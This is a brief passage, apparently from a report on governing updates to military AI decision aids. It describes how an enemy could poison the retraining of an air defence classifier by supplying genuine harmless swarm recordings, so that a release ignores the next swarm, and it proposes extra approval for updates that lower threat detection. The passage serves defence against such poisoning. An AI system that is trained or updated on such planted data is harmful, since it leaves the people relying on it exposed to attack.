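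A pre-approved update process carries a risk in air defence that it does not carry in medical diagnosis, because an enemy could deliberately supply harmless cases for retraining. Developers might follow the plan exactly, retrain the aid on 200 genuine recordings of harmless swarms and release a version that ignores the next swarm. Under a plan for an air defence aid, an update that makes the aid more likely to classify a type of object as a threat could therefore go ahead after the agreed tests, including tests for false alarms. An update that makes it less likely to do so should also need approval from someone who has considered why the enemy might want that change.
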